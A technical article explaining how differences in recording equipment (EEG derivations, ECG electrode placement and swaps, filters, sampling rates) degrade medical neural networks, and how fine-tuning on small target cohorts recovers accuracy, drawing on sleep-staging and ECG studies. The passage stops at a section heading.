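# Adapting Medical Neural Networks to Different Recording Equipment by Transfer Learning

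## Recordings, channels and the terms of transfer learning

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one dataset and then reusing it on another, usually after further training. In medicine, the two datasets often come from different recording equipment. Neural networks can assign a diagnosis or sleep stage to each segment of the electrical signals that electrodes pick up from the brain, heart, eyes and muscles, but they lose accuracy when the electrodes, amplifiers or filters differ from those used to record their training data. The usual remedy is to take a network trained on a large dataset and continue training it on recordings from a small group of patients who wore the new equipment. Researchers have studied this most closely in sleep medicine.

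Phan, Chén and colleagues (2019), in *Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging via Deep Transfer Learning*, trained a network on whole-night recordings of 200 people from hospital sleep laboratories, taken from the public Montreal Archive of Sleep Studies. The network used a single brain signal to label every 30 seconds of the night as waking or one of four stages of sleep. They then ran it on recordings from twelve volunteers who had worn a flexible strip of electrodes around the ear. Its accuracy (the share of 30-second stretches where its label matched the human expert's) fell from 84.5% within the archive to 10.6%, while random guessing would have given about 20%. The volunteers were healthy and the stages were the same, so the most likely cause is the difference in the signal.

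### What the electrodes record

An amplifier measures the voltage between two electrodes, and their positions determine which organ dominates the recording. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record brain activity. Electro-oculography (EOG) uses electrodes beside the eyes to record eye movement, which shifts the voltage because each eyeball carries a small standing charge. Electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity, in sleep studies mostly at the chin and on the legs, and electrocardiography (ECG) records the heartbeat. A full overnight sleep study, or polysomnography, records all four along with breathing, blood oxygen and body position.

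Each of these signals contains activity from more than one source. An eye channel, for example, also picks up activity from the front of the brain and the face muscles. Phan and colleagues found that their network could identify sleep stages in the Montreal overnight recordings almost as well from the eye channel alone (83.9%) as from the brain channel alone.

A channel is one recorded signal, and its derivation is the pair of electrodes it is measured between. For the derivation F3-M2, the recorder subtracts the voltage at M2, on the bone behind the right ear, from the voltage at F3, on the left front of the scalp. The labels come from the international 10–20 system, a standard map of electrode positions on the head. F, C and O stand for frontal, central and occipital (the back of the head), odd numbers mark the left side, even numbers mark the right, and z marks the midline. Many papers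 write A1 and A2 for M1 and M2. A derivation can also compare one group of electrodes with another. Mikkelsen, Ebajemito and colleagues (2018), in *Machine‐learning‐derived sleep–wake staging from around‐the‐ear electroencephalogram*, tried several such groupings on the ear strip. The collapse described above happened with the grouping that compared two electrodes at the front of the right-hand strip with two at the back.

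The montage is the full set of electrode positions and derivations in a recording. *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008) describes the montage in the 2007 scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, whose rules most sleep laboratories follow. This montage has three EEG derivations (F4-M1, C4-M1 and O2-M1), one EOG derivation for each eye, one EMG derivation at the chin, and backup electrodes on the other side of the head in case a main electrode fails. The usual filters keep 0.3 to 35 Hz in the EEG and 10 to 100 Hz in the EMG.

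Cardiologists call a channel a lead. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads from ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. Lead I is the left arm minus the right arm, lead II the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III the left leg minus the left arm, so lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. Three more leads compare one limb with the average of the other two, and the six chest leads compare each chest electrode with the average of three limbs. The six limb leads therefore hold only two independent signals. This helps when a 12-lead network has to use recordings from a device with fewer electrodes. A sleep study records one lead, a version of lead II with the electrodes on the torso.

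Two laboratories can follow the sleep manual and still record different signals. In *Assessment of Human Sleep Depth Is Being De-Standardized*, Kemp, van Someren and colleagues (2013) pointed out that scorers worldwide once judged sleep depth from a single derivation, C4-M1, and that the Academy had accepted three more since 2007. They recorded six derivations at once in 29 patients. Slow waves in deep sleep differed in amplitude by up to 60% among the accepted derivations. Scorers identify deep sleep by counting waves above a fixed 75 microvolts, so a hospital's choice of electrodes affects how much deep sleep its patients appear to have.

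Recordings also differ for practical reasons. The laboratory in *Better Sleep in a Strange Bed?*, a study of South African women with post-traumatic stress disorder, recorded scalp electrodes both against the ears and against neighbouring scalp electrodes. Recording against the ears gives better resolution, but several channels are lost at once if an ear electrode comes loose. Archives also contain recordings from old equipment, such as a dataset in *Aging disrupts the temporal organization of slow oscillations beyond density reduction* from a modified Walkman-style cassette recorder that took 100 samples a second on two EEG channels. Home devices are designed largely to avoid the hospital montage. In *Sleep EEG Derived From Behind-the-Ear Electrodes (cEEGrid) Compared to Standard Polysomnography*, by Sterr, Ebajemito and colleagues (2018), fitting the standard electrodes required a well-trained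 technician and about 45 minutes, while fitting the ear strips, which carry ten electrodes each, took 20 minutes.

### Scoring a night by hand

Sleep staging divides the night into 30-second epochs and assigns each one a stage: wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. N1 is the lightest sleep and N3 the deepest. A trained scorer labels the epochs on a screen. If an epoch contains two stages, the scorer chooses the one that fills more of it. Some labels also depend on other epochs. For example, once a sleep spindle or K complex (both in the table below) has marked the start of N2, later epochs with neither still count as N2 until something ends the stage.

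Two scorers rarely produce the same night. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two scorers give the same label to 85% of epochs, and that chance, given how often each of them uses each stage, would bring them together on 30%. Then

kappa = (0.85 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Chance agreement depends on the mix of sleep stages. If two scorers each label half the epochs N2, they will both choose N2 by chance in a quarter of all epochs. When chance agreement is 0.50, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.70, so kappas from cohorts with very different mixes of stages are not strictly comparable.

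Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, pooled eleven studies of human scorers and found an overall kappa of 0.76. The table gives their kappa for each stage beside the signs that scorers look for.

| Stage | Main signs in the recording | Kappa between human scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) at the back of the head for more than half the epoch; blinks | 0.70 |
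| N1 | Alpha gives way to weak activity, mostly 4–7 Hz; slow eye movements | 0.24 |
| N2 | Sleep spindles (bursts of 11–16 Hz lasting at least half a second) or K complexes (a sharp negative wave, then a positive one) | 0.57 |
| N3 | Slow waves (0.5–2 Hz) above 75 microvolts in at least 20% of the epoch | 0.57 |
| REM | Rapid eye movements; chin muscle tone at its lowest | 0.69 |

Scorers agree least on N1. One explanation, reported in the 2025 review *Polysomnography in Transition*, is that traces of alpha rhythm persist while a person falls asleep, so the moment of sleep onset is hard to pinpoint. The largest comparison of scorers, *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013), covered more than 2,500 scorers and 1,800 epochs. Scorers matched the majority's choice 82.6% of the time overall but only 63.0% for N1 and 67.4% for N3, and they had particular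 trouble with the last epoch of wake before sleep.

Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Two reviewers in *Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* reached a mean kappa of 0.71 before they resolved their disagreements. Three scorers in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.93 on a version of kappa for more than two people. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* reports only 0.54 between two scorers. However, the researchers chose 21 of the 31 recordings because a network and the first scorer disagreed on them, so a random sample would give a higher figure.

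Scorers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In the study by Sterr and colleagues, two technologists agreed on 99.3% of epochs from the ear strip, but when one technologist scored both the strip and the standard recording of the same night, the two sets of labels matched in only 58.5% of epochs. Phan and colleagues therefore took their labels for the ear-strip nights from the standard recording.

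### A network that stages sleep

Many staging networks take a sequence of consecutive epochs and output a sequence of labels, a design that Phan and Mikkelsen call sequence-to-sequence staging in *Automatic Sleep Staging of EEG Signals* (2021). The networks in the ear-strip experiment take 20 epochs, or ten minutes, at a time.

The feature layers come first and process one epoch at a time. At 100 samples a second, an epoch holds 3,000 numbers per channel, which these layers reduce to a much shorter list called the feature vector. Phan and colleagues built two versions. SeqSleepNet+ starts from an image of the epoch's frequencies over time, while DeepSleepNet+ passes the raw voltage through two banks of filters, one fine and one coarse in time. Both learn their features in training, so nobody has to design a spindle detector by hand. Because these layers are closest to the input, a change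 of equipment affects them first.

The sequence layers then process the 20 feature vectors in order. In both versions they form a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each epoch to the next. The network runs once forwards and once backwards, so its output for each epoch depends on the epochs before and after it. Human scorers use context in much the same way, and they need it to apply rules such as the one for continuing N2.

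The output layer turns each description into five probabilities, one per stage, and the most probable stage becomes the label. During training, the program computes a penalty for each epoch, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human scorer's stage. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The program then adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to reduce the total penalty. In use, the ten-minute window moves forward one epoch at a time, so each epoch gets up to 20 sets of probabilities, which the program merges into one decision.

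U-Sleep, the starting point for *Unsupervised domain transfer* (Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard and colleagues, 2026), has no recurrent part. Twelve blocks of layers compress the recording, twelve more expand it to give a sleep stage estimate for every sample, and a last step pools those estimates into one label for each 30-second segment.

### Source dataset, target cohort and fine-tuning

The source dataset is the large labelled collection on which a network is first trained, here the recordings of the 200 Montreal sleepers. After this training, it is called a pretrained network. Some pretrained networks are foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings, often without labels, and intended for many tasks. The target cohort is the small group of people recorded with the new equipment. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the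 data it is used on. Channel mismatch is a distribution shift in the number, position or type of channels.

Direct transfer applies the pretrained network to the new recordings with no further training. It needs no labels for those recordings, and it produced the 10.6% figure. Training from scratch starts a new network from random weights and uses only the target cohort. Phan and colleagues estimate that expert-level staging requires training data from hundreds or thousands of people, which a small study can't supply. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on the target cohort.

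Direct transfer and fine-tuning differ in how many of the pretrained network's weights can change during training on the target cohort. Let θ be all the weights and θ′ the ones that can change. In direct transfer, θ′ is empty. In fine-tuning, θ′ can equal θ, so that the whole network adapts, or include only some of the weights, for example when a researcher retrains only the sequence and output layers. The other layers are then frozen, meaning their weights keep their pretrained values.

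### Scores for a network

Accuracy can stay high even when a network fails on a rare stage. If N1 fills 5% of a night, a network that never outputs N1 loses only five percentage points of accuracy for it. Macro-F1 drops much more, because it is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five stages. The F1 score for one stage is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of epochs the network correctly assigned to that stage, FP the number it wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of that stage's epochs it missed. A network that never outputs N1 scores zero on that stage, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.80 however well it does on the other four.

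ECG tasks are often yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recording shows an abnormal rhythm. For these tasks, researchers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it would not change if new equipment raised every patient's score by the same amount, even though this could push many healthy people over the alarm threshold.

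All of these scores treat human labels as the truth. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* takes the agreement between experts as an upper bound on automatic scoring. That bound is fair when the labels come from one scorer, as they often do in a small cohort, but it doesn't hold when they come from a consensus. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, on recordings that five doctors from three centres had each scored. Measured against the doctors' consensus on 25 healthy sleepers, the ensemble reached a macro-F1 of 85.2% and the best single doctor reached 80.8%. On 55 people with sleep apnoea, the figures were 80.2% and 75.9%. A network that reaches a kappa of 0.76 against a single scorer may therefore have little left to gain, and some of its apparent gain from fine-tuning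 may come from learning that scorer's habits.

### Why target cohorts are small

Labelling a single recording may take two hours, according to Ahangarkiasari and colleagues. At that rate, an expert would need 24 hours to label a dozen nights and 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to label an archive the size of Montreal's.

Collecting data with a new device takes extra work. Each volunteer has to wear the standard electrodes along with the device, because the standard recording supplies the labels, and someone then has to align the two recordings. Sterr and colleagues recruited 20 people for the ear strip but could use the recordings of only 15, and Phan and colleagues kept 12 of the same 20. The 15 were mostly good sleepers who spent one night in one laboratory, so their recordings are weak evidence about the patients who might eventually wear the strip at home.

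Source datasets have grown much larger. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained on up to 27,494 recordings from the National Sleep Research Resource, a public repository in the United States, well over a hundred times as many as in the Montreal dataset. No repository can supply that many recordings from a device that only a few dozen people have worn.

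## How different equipment changes the signal a network receives

The signal a sleep-staging network receives depends on the sleeper's brain, which electrodes the recorder subtracts from each other, where the electrodes sit, how well they touch the skin, and how the amplifier, filters and software change the voltage. Phan and colleagues call the combined effect of a device's hardware and software its transfer function. Two devices with different transfer functions can store different numbers for the same person on the same night.

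### Derivation

Every derivation is a subtraction, so the choice of the second electrode matters as much as the first. Take an invented slow wave that measures 90 µV from trough to peak at F3, 75 µV at F4 and 10 µV at M2, and that reaches all three electrodes at the same moment:

F3-M2 = 90 − 10 = 80 µV

F3-F4 = 90 − 75 = 15 µV

A slow wave counts towards N3 only if it exceeds 75 µV, so this one counts in the first derivation but not in the second, although the brain activity was the same. Strictly, the 75 µV rule doesn't apply to F3-F4. *From macro to micro* (2024), a review of research on deep sleep, notes that the scoring manual defines the threshold for a frontal electrode measured against the opposite mastoid (the bone behind the ear) and gives no threshold for the other derivations it accepts.

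Multiplying the F3-F4 signal by 80/15 would bring the wave back to 80 µV, but it would also multiply everything the subtraction did not cancel, such as muscle activity on one side of the forehead, by more than five. The right factor also changes from wave to wave, because slow waves travel across the brain. If the invented wave repeats once a second and reaches F4 a tenth of a second after F3, the difference between the two electrodes grows from 15 to about 53 µV.

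Van Der Aar, Van Den Ende and colleagues (2024), in *Deep transfer learning for automated single-lead EEG sleep staging*, propose that this kind of cancellation made a network trained on F3-M2 label roughly half of the N3 epochs as N2 when it received F3-F4. The ear strip is probably affected too, since it compares electrodes a few centimetres apart.

Smaller changes of derivation also matter. Kemp and colleagues recorded 29 patients and found that slow waves were on average 20% larger in F4-M1 than in the traditional C4-M1, and about 25% smaller in Fz-Cz and Fpz-E1 (a forehead electrode against one beside the eye). They suggested replacing the single 75 µV threshold with 90 µV for F4-M1, 57 µV for Fz-Cz and 56 µV for Fpz-E1. These thresholds correct the average difference, but people still vary considerably. After Kemp and colleagues removed the effects that all derivations share, such as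 age and depth of sleep, the amplitude in C4-M1 still differed about twofold between the patients at the two extremes, and in F4-M1 by about 50%.

### Electrode position

The effect of moving an electrode is easiest to calculate for the heart. At any instant, its electrical activity behaves roughly like a single arrow with a strength and a direction, and each lead records the part of the arrow that points along the lead's own direction. If the arrow has strength |v| and makes an angle φ with the lead, the lead records

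e = |v| cos φ

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LVCG*, write the same relation for all twelve leads as E = Av, where v holds the arrow's three coordinates and each row of the matrix A holds the direction of one lead. In their version of the standard geometry, lead I points towards the patient's left arm, lead II points 60° below lead I, and lead III points 120° below lead I. Neighbouring chest leads are mostly about 30° apart, so an electrode misplaced by 20° is about two-thirds of the way to the next lead.

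The effect of those 20° depends on where the arrow points. Suppose the arrow's strength is 1 mV and the displacement turns the lead away from it.

| Angle between arrow and lead | Voltage before | Voltage after a 20° displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 mV | 0.94 mV |
| 40° | 0.77 mV | 0.50 mV |
| 80° | 0.17 mV | −0.17 mV |

The arrow changes direction during each heartbeat, so a single displacement changes different parts of the beat by different factors. If the tall spike of the beat points straight along the lead and the T wave (the slower wave that follows) points 80° away from it, a displacement that shrinks the spike by only 6% can turn the T wave upside down. Rescaling the signal cannot undo that. An upside-down T wave is one of the signs doctors look for when they suspect a heart attack.

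Huang and colleagues simulated errors of this sort to test LVCG, a network they had pretrained on about 800,000 hospital ECGs. LVCG uses the matrix A to work back from the leads to the arrow, then processes the arrow instead of the leads. At test time they rotated the directions in A and left the recordings unchanged. The average AUROC over six classification tasks was 67.55% without rotation, 67.56% at 10° and 67.39% at 30°. At 150° it fell to 51.73%, which is close to guessing. Adding random errors to the entries of A lowered AUROC by at most 0.14 points.

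This is encouraging for small misplacements, but the test was mild. The rotation seems to turn all twelve leads together, as if the heart lay at a different angle in the chest. A misplaced electrode moves one lead and leaves the rest, so the leads are no longer consistent with one another. The classifiers had also learned from only 1% of the available labels, and a small error may do little to lower a score that starts at 67.55%. Huang and colleagues caution that they used no recordings with documented misplacements and that the result does not imply robustness to every geometric error. They also note that a single arrow is a simplified model of the chest's electrical field. Most ECG networks have no matrix A and use the leads as recorded.

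### Swapped electrodes

Sometimes every electrode is in a correct position but the cables are crossed. The commonest example to work through is a swap of the two arms. With RA, LA and LL for the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg, the recorder should compute

I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA

When the arm cables trade places, it computes

I′ = RA − LA = −I

II′ = LL − LA = III

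III′ = LL − RA = II

Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down and exchanges leads II and III. The chest leads don't change, because they are measured against the average of the three limb voltages, which stays the same. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* (Krasteva, Jekova and Schmid, 2019) derives such rules for many combinations of electrodes. Swaps that involve a chest electrode are more awkward. In the European colour scheme, the left-arm cable and the second chest cable are both yellow, and exchanging them shifts the reference of all six chest leads. When the researchers deliberately made that swap in 25 healthy volunteers, the correlation between the new lead V2 and the correct one was only 0.46. If the right-arm cable is attached to the right leg instead, lead II measures the voltage between the two legs and becomes almost flat.

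Swapping the arm electrodes loses no information, and simple arithmetic can undo it, but often nobody notices the swap. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* found reversals in 1.5% of the ECGs at one hospital. Krasteva and colleagues cite earlier figures of 0.8% for limb reversals in standard ECGs and 7.5% in Holter recorders, the portable devices that patients wear for a day or more. This is another way the recordings differ when a network trained on hospital data is moved to wearable devices.

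*Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a 58-year-old man with a normal heart rhythm whose automated reading reported a heart attack when his arm electrodes were reversed.

### Missing channels

A home device may record one ECG lead where a hospital records twelve, or one EEG channel where a sleep laboratory also records eye and chin channels. Two limb leads are enough to calculate the other four, but one is not enough to calculate any of the others, and even all six cannot reproduce the chest leads exactly. In sleep staging, muscle tone is one of the main signs that separate REM sleep from quiet waking, and without a chin channel the network must rely on the trace of it in the EEG.

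### Electrode contact and the amplifier

In the laboratory, a conductive gel or paste connects each electrode to the skin. Many wearable devices use dry electrodes, which are quicker to fit but make a poorer electrical connection. A poor connection lets in more mains interference, and each small movement of the electrode adds a jump or slow drift to the signal. Van Der Aar and colleagues note that dry electrodes give lower signal quality and slightly different EEG information. However, their F3-F4 recordings came from standard laboratory electrodes, so electrode type did not cause the confusion of N3 with N2.

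Bad contact can make a recording unusable. Phan and colleagues discarded six ear-strip nights because of excessive artefacts and missing data, so the accuracy of 10.6% came from the cleaner recordings.

*TRACE* (2026), which presents an ECG network, tests robustness by simulating recording faults. It adds random noise with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the lead to represent contaminated contacts, adds a 0.2 Hz wave to represent drift from breathing, and sets two randomly chosen leads to zero to represent disconnected electrodes. The usual preprocessing, which removes everything below 0.5 Hz, would take out most of the drift, so that part of the test shows what happens on a device whose software skips this step.

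The amplifier multiplies the voltage before the recorder digitises it. *Morning and Evening-Type Differences in Slow Waves during NREM Sleep*, a 2011 study, used a gain of 10,000, which turns a 75 µV wave into 0.75 V. The software normally divides the recorded values by the same factor. If it uses the wrong factor, or if one archive stores microvolts and another millivolts, the waves keep their shape but reach the network at the wrong amplitude, possibly off by a factor of 1,000.

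Many amplifiers also filter out very slow changes in voltage, and their manuals may specify this filter by its time constant. A time constant of τ seconds corresponds to a cutoff frequency of 1/(2πτ) Hz. According to the University of Zurich's *Filter characteristics*, the amplifier in its sleep laboratory has a time constant of one second, which gives a cutoff of 0.16 Hz, and users can't switch this filter off.

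### Filters

A high-pass filter weakens slow signals and lets fast ones through. For the simplest kind, a first-order filter with cutoff frequency c, the gain at frequency f is

gain = f / √(f² + c²)

The gain at the cutoff frequency is about 0.71. For a 90 µV wave at 1 Hz, a cutoff of 0.3 Hz gives a gain of 1/√1.09, or 0.96, which reduces the wave to 86 µV. A cutoff of 1 Hz gives a gain of 1/√2, which reduces it to 64 µV, below the threshold for N3. The table shows the same calculation across the range of frequencies that scorers accept as slow waves.

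| Frequency of a 90 µV wave | 0.16 Hz cutoff | 0.3 Hz cutoff | 1 Hz cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 86 µV | 77 µV | 40 µV |
| 1 Hz | 89 µV | 86 µV | 64 µV |
| 2 Hz | 90 µV | 89 µV | 80 µV |

A simple high-pass filter weakens the slowest waves most, so it changes the balance between slow and fast activity as well as the signal's overall size. It also shifts waves in time. With a cutoff of 1 Hz, a 1 Hz wave comes out an eighth of a second early while faster activity hardly shifts, so a wave made of several frequencies changes shape. Steeper filters change size and timing by different amounts, and some software filters avoid the time shift.

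Low-pass filters weaken high frequencies more than low ones. Lecture notes from Penn State give the gain of a first-order low-pass filter as 1/√(1 + (f/c)²), where f is the signal's frequency and c is the filter's cutoff. With a cutoff of 35 Hz, a 13 Hz sleep spindle keeps 94% of its amplitude, while muscle activity at 70 Hz keeps 45%.

The recorded frequency range varies considerably between studies. The 2011 study kept 0.3 to 100 Hz, and Van Der Aar and colleagues kept 0.2 to 49 Hz. Among the ECG studies, Krasteva and colleagues recorded from 0.5 to 25 Hz, which rounds off the sharp spike of the heartbeat, while Huang and colleagues kept 0.67 to 40 Hz.

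Filter settings can differ within a single study. In *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention*, the laboratory recorded at 0.16 to 80 Hz, then narrowed the signal to 0.32 to 35 Hz before scoring it. A network trained on the original recordings from such a study would learn from labels that scorers had based on the narrower signal.

### Sampling rate and scaling

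A network's filters span a fixed number of samples, so a 50-sample filter covers half a second at 100 samples a second and a fifth of a second at 250. If a network trained at 100 samples a second receives an unconverted recording made at 250, a 13 Hz spindle has the same shape, sample for sample, as a 5.2 Hz wave in the training data. Spindles are a sign of N2, but 5.2 Hz falls in the band that scorers associate with N1. Resampling, which recalculates the signal at the training rate, easily avoids this error.

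Resampling to a lower rate can add false frequencies to a recording. At 100 samples a second, a signal cannot represent anything faster than 50 Hz, and any faster activity appears at a lower frequency. For example, mains interference at 60 Hz appears at 40 Hz. The software therefore has to filter out the faster activity before resampling. The Zurich laboratory applies a 49 Hz low-pass filter before it reduces its recordings from 512 to 128 samples a second.

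Most pipelines finish by scaling the signal, often by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Calculating both values from the new recording removes any constant gain error, including one caused by confusing millivolts with microvolts, but reusing the values from the source dataset leaves the error in place. Scaling can also remove useful information, because lead II of an ECG no longer equals lead I plus lead III once each lead is divided by a different number.

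### Why the network fails on such input

A filter in the first layer multiplies a short stretch of signal by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is large when the signal has the shape that the weights describe. A common next step subtracts a learned threshold and replaces negative results with zero. Imagine a filter that responds to slow waves in proportion to their height h and has learned a threshold of 50 µV:

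output = max(0, h − 50)

The filter outputs 30 for the 80 µV wave in F3-M2. The same wave measures 15 µV in F3-F4, where the filter outputs zero, as it did during lighter sleep in training. The later layers then have no evidence of deep sleep, so N2 is a reasonable output. An upside-down wave also gives zero, because its height enters the formula with a minus sign. Real networks have hundreds of filters, and some respond to inverted shapes, but the later layers have learned what each filter's output means from the training data alone.

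A sleep-staging network also uses neighbouring epochs to classify each epoch, so errors can spread. If the first layers miss the slow waves throughout a half-hour of deep sleep, the neighbouring epochs also support the wrong stage.

The number and order of the channels raise a separate problem. With several channels, the output of a first-layer filter at time t is

output(t) = Σ w(c, s) · x(c, t − s)

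where x(c, t − s) is the value of channel c a few samples earlier, w(c, s) is the weight for that channel and delay, and the sum covers all channels and delays. Each channel has its own weights. A network trained on twelve leads has twelve sets, and the calculation can't run with three. If two leads change places, it runs without any complaint and multiplies each lead by the other's weights.

Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, showed that a network's performance can depend heavily on which input position a signal occupies. They tested networks trained on 12-lead hospital ECGs on recordings from an adhesive chest patch, whose single lead matches none of the standard twelve. Most of these networks need the empty positions filled, usually with zeros. The researchers put the patch signal in each position in turn and kept everything else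 the same. ECGFounder's AUROC ranged from 51.6%, close to chance, with the signal in the aVR position to 73.9% in the V1 position. The AUROC of ST-MEM, which labels each lead and can leave positions empty, ranged from 50.0% to 82.0%.

### Inputs, labels and patients

All of these changes are distribution shifts, but they don't all call for the same remedy. Let x stand for the signal in an epoch and y for its label. The training data have some joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each signal occurs with each label, and a shift is any change in it. The joint distribution splits into two parts:

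P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which signals occur, and P(y | x) describes which label belongs to a given signal.

In the mildest case, only P(x), the distribution of input signals, changes. A new device might record many more epochs with mains interference, but a scorer would still label them as before. The network fails on these epochs because its training data contained few of them, though the rule it learned is still correct.

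Often P(y | x) changes too. By the thresholds that Kemp and colleagues suggest, 1 Hz waves that measure 70 µV in the file count as slow waves if the file holds Fz-Cz but not if it holds F4-M1. A network that learned its rule on one derivation will therefore mislabel these waves on the other, even if it learned the rule perfectly. A change in the scoring rules has the same effect. Phan and colleagues' source dataset already contained some of this variation, because experts had scored part of the Montreal archive by the current manual and part by its predecessor.

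The mix of patients can also change, and with it P(y), the share of each label. Van Der Aar and colleagues trained their network on healthy volunteers, who were 36 years old on average and spent 43% of the night in N2 and 19% in N3. Their patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams, were 65 on average and spent 41% in N2 and 13% in N3. If an epoch's signal fits N2 and N3 equally well, the probability that it is N3 is 19/(43 + 19), or 31%, for the volunteers and 13/(41 + 13), or 24%, for the patients, even with the same electrodes and amplifier.

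*ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides shifts slightly differently for ECGs, defining a sensor shift as a change in P(x | y), the distribution of signals for a given label. This definition suits new equipment because N3 is still N3 but looks different in the recording. Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x), links the two descriptions, so new equipment usually also changes the correct label for a given signal.

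In practice, several shifts tend to occur together. Vavaroutas and colleagues give the example of a network trained on young adults and then applied to elderly patients recorded with a different device. Van Der Aar and colleagues separated the change in patients from the change in recording by taking F3-M2 and F3-F4 from the same nights at a single sleep centre, so that only the derivation changed within each group of patients.

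## Measuring the loss of accuracy and finding its cause

A few labelled recordings can show whether a network needs retraining. The researcher starts by recording perhaps a dozen people who wear the new and the standard equipment on the same night. They then apply the network to the new equipment's recordings without retraining it (direct transfer) and calculate kappa for each person to measure agreement with the labels.

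A direct-transfer kappa of 0.60 may be due to the new equipment, but the patients may also be harder to stage than the source volunteers, or the local scorers may draw the line between N1 and N2 in a different place. The researcher therefore also needs the network's kappa on people it was not trained on, recorded with the original equipment, and the kappa of a new network trained from scratch on the new recordings. If the new network does much better than direct transfer, the new recordings still contain the information needed for staging, but the rules the old network learned do not suit them.

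### A model case from one sleep centre

Van Der Aar and colleagues ran this comparison on eight target cohorts. All the recordings came from a single Dutch sleep centre, so differences in recording set-up and scorer training did not affect the result. Their network, TinySleepNet, has 1.3 million weights and takes one EEG channel as input. They trained it on F3-M2 in 94 healthy volunteers and tested it on 60 healthy people, 60 with obstructive sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing), 60 with insomnia and 22 with REM sleep behaviour disorder. They matched the three larger groups for age and tested every group on both F3-M2 and F3-F4. The 60 healthy people were among the 94 volunteers, so the researchers trained the network ten times, each time leaving out the people they would test it on.

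The table gives the mean kappa and the standard deviation between people.

| Group | Channel | Direct transfer | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | F3-M2 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | – |
| Healthy | F3-F4 | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | – |
| Sleep apnoea | F3-M2 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Sleep apnoea | F3-F4 | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.11 |
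| Insomnia | F3-M2 | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Insomnia | F3-F4 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.11 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder | F3-M2 | 0.60 ± 0.13 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.08 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder | F3-F4 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |

In healthy people, the change of channel lowered the score by 0.31, and training from scratch on F3-F4 recovered 0.24 of that. The best achievable score also seems to be lower on F3-F4. Networks trained from scratch on it scored 0.04 or 0.05 below those trained from scratch on F3-M2 in every group, which Van Der Aar and colleagues tentatively attribute to cancellation between the two electrodes. Human scorers may face a similar limit. The researchers cite three studies in which scorers reached kappas of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.78 with each other on recordings from frontal wearable electrodes.

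The pattern of errors helps to find the cause. After direct transfer to F3-F4, the network labelled between 46.0% and 61.4% of N3 epochs as N2, depending on the group. Networks trained on F3-F4 did better on N3, so the channel still carries signs of deep sleep, though in a different form. An audit should therefore include the confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of the scorer's stage and the network's stage. When most errors fall in one cell, a specific feature of the signal has probably changed, and a network can often relearn it. Noise would be more likely to produce errors in every stage.

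Agreement also varied widely between people, which the means do not show. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement. With direct transfer, 98% of the healthy group exceeded 0.6 on F3-M2, but only 35% did on F3-F4.

Sleep apnoea lowered kappa by 0.10, to 0.74, on the original channel, and retraining recovered almost none of the loss. A network trained from scratch on people with sleep apnoea also reached 0.74, and fine-tuning reached 0.75. The pattern was the same for insomnia. Nights with either disorder are probably harder for any network to stage, perhaps because the sleep is more broken.

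REM sleep behaviour disorder was different, because fine-tuning raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.67 on the original channel. Training from scratch reached only 0.58, most likely because 22 patients are too few. In a small cohort, a trial fine-tuning is therefore a better guide than training from scratch to the accuracy a channel allows. The patients were also more than twenty years older than the other groups, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the disorder from those of age. An earlier study that the researchers cite found a kappa of 0.54 in such patients and 0.73 in healthy people of the same age, which suggests that age explains only part of the loss. The networks found only 26.1% to 61.6% of these patients' REM sleep. People with this disorder keep their muscle tone in REM sleep, and the researchers suspect that frontal EEG channels pick it up.

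### Separating the equipment from the patients and the scorers

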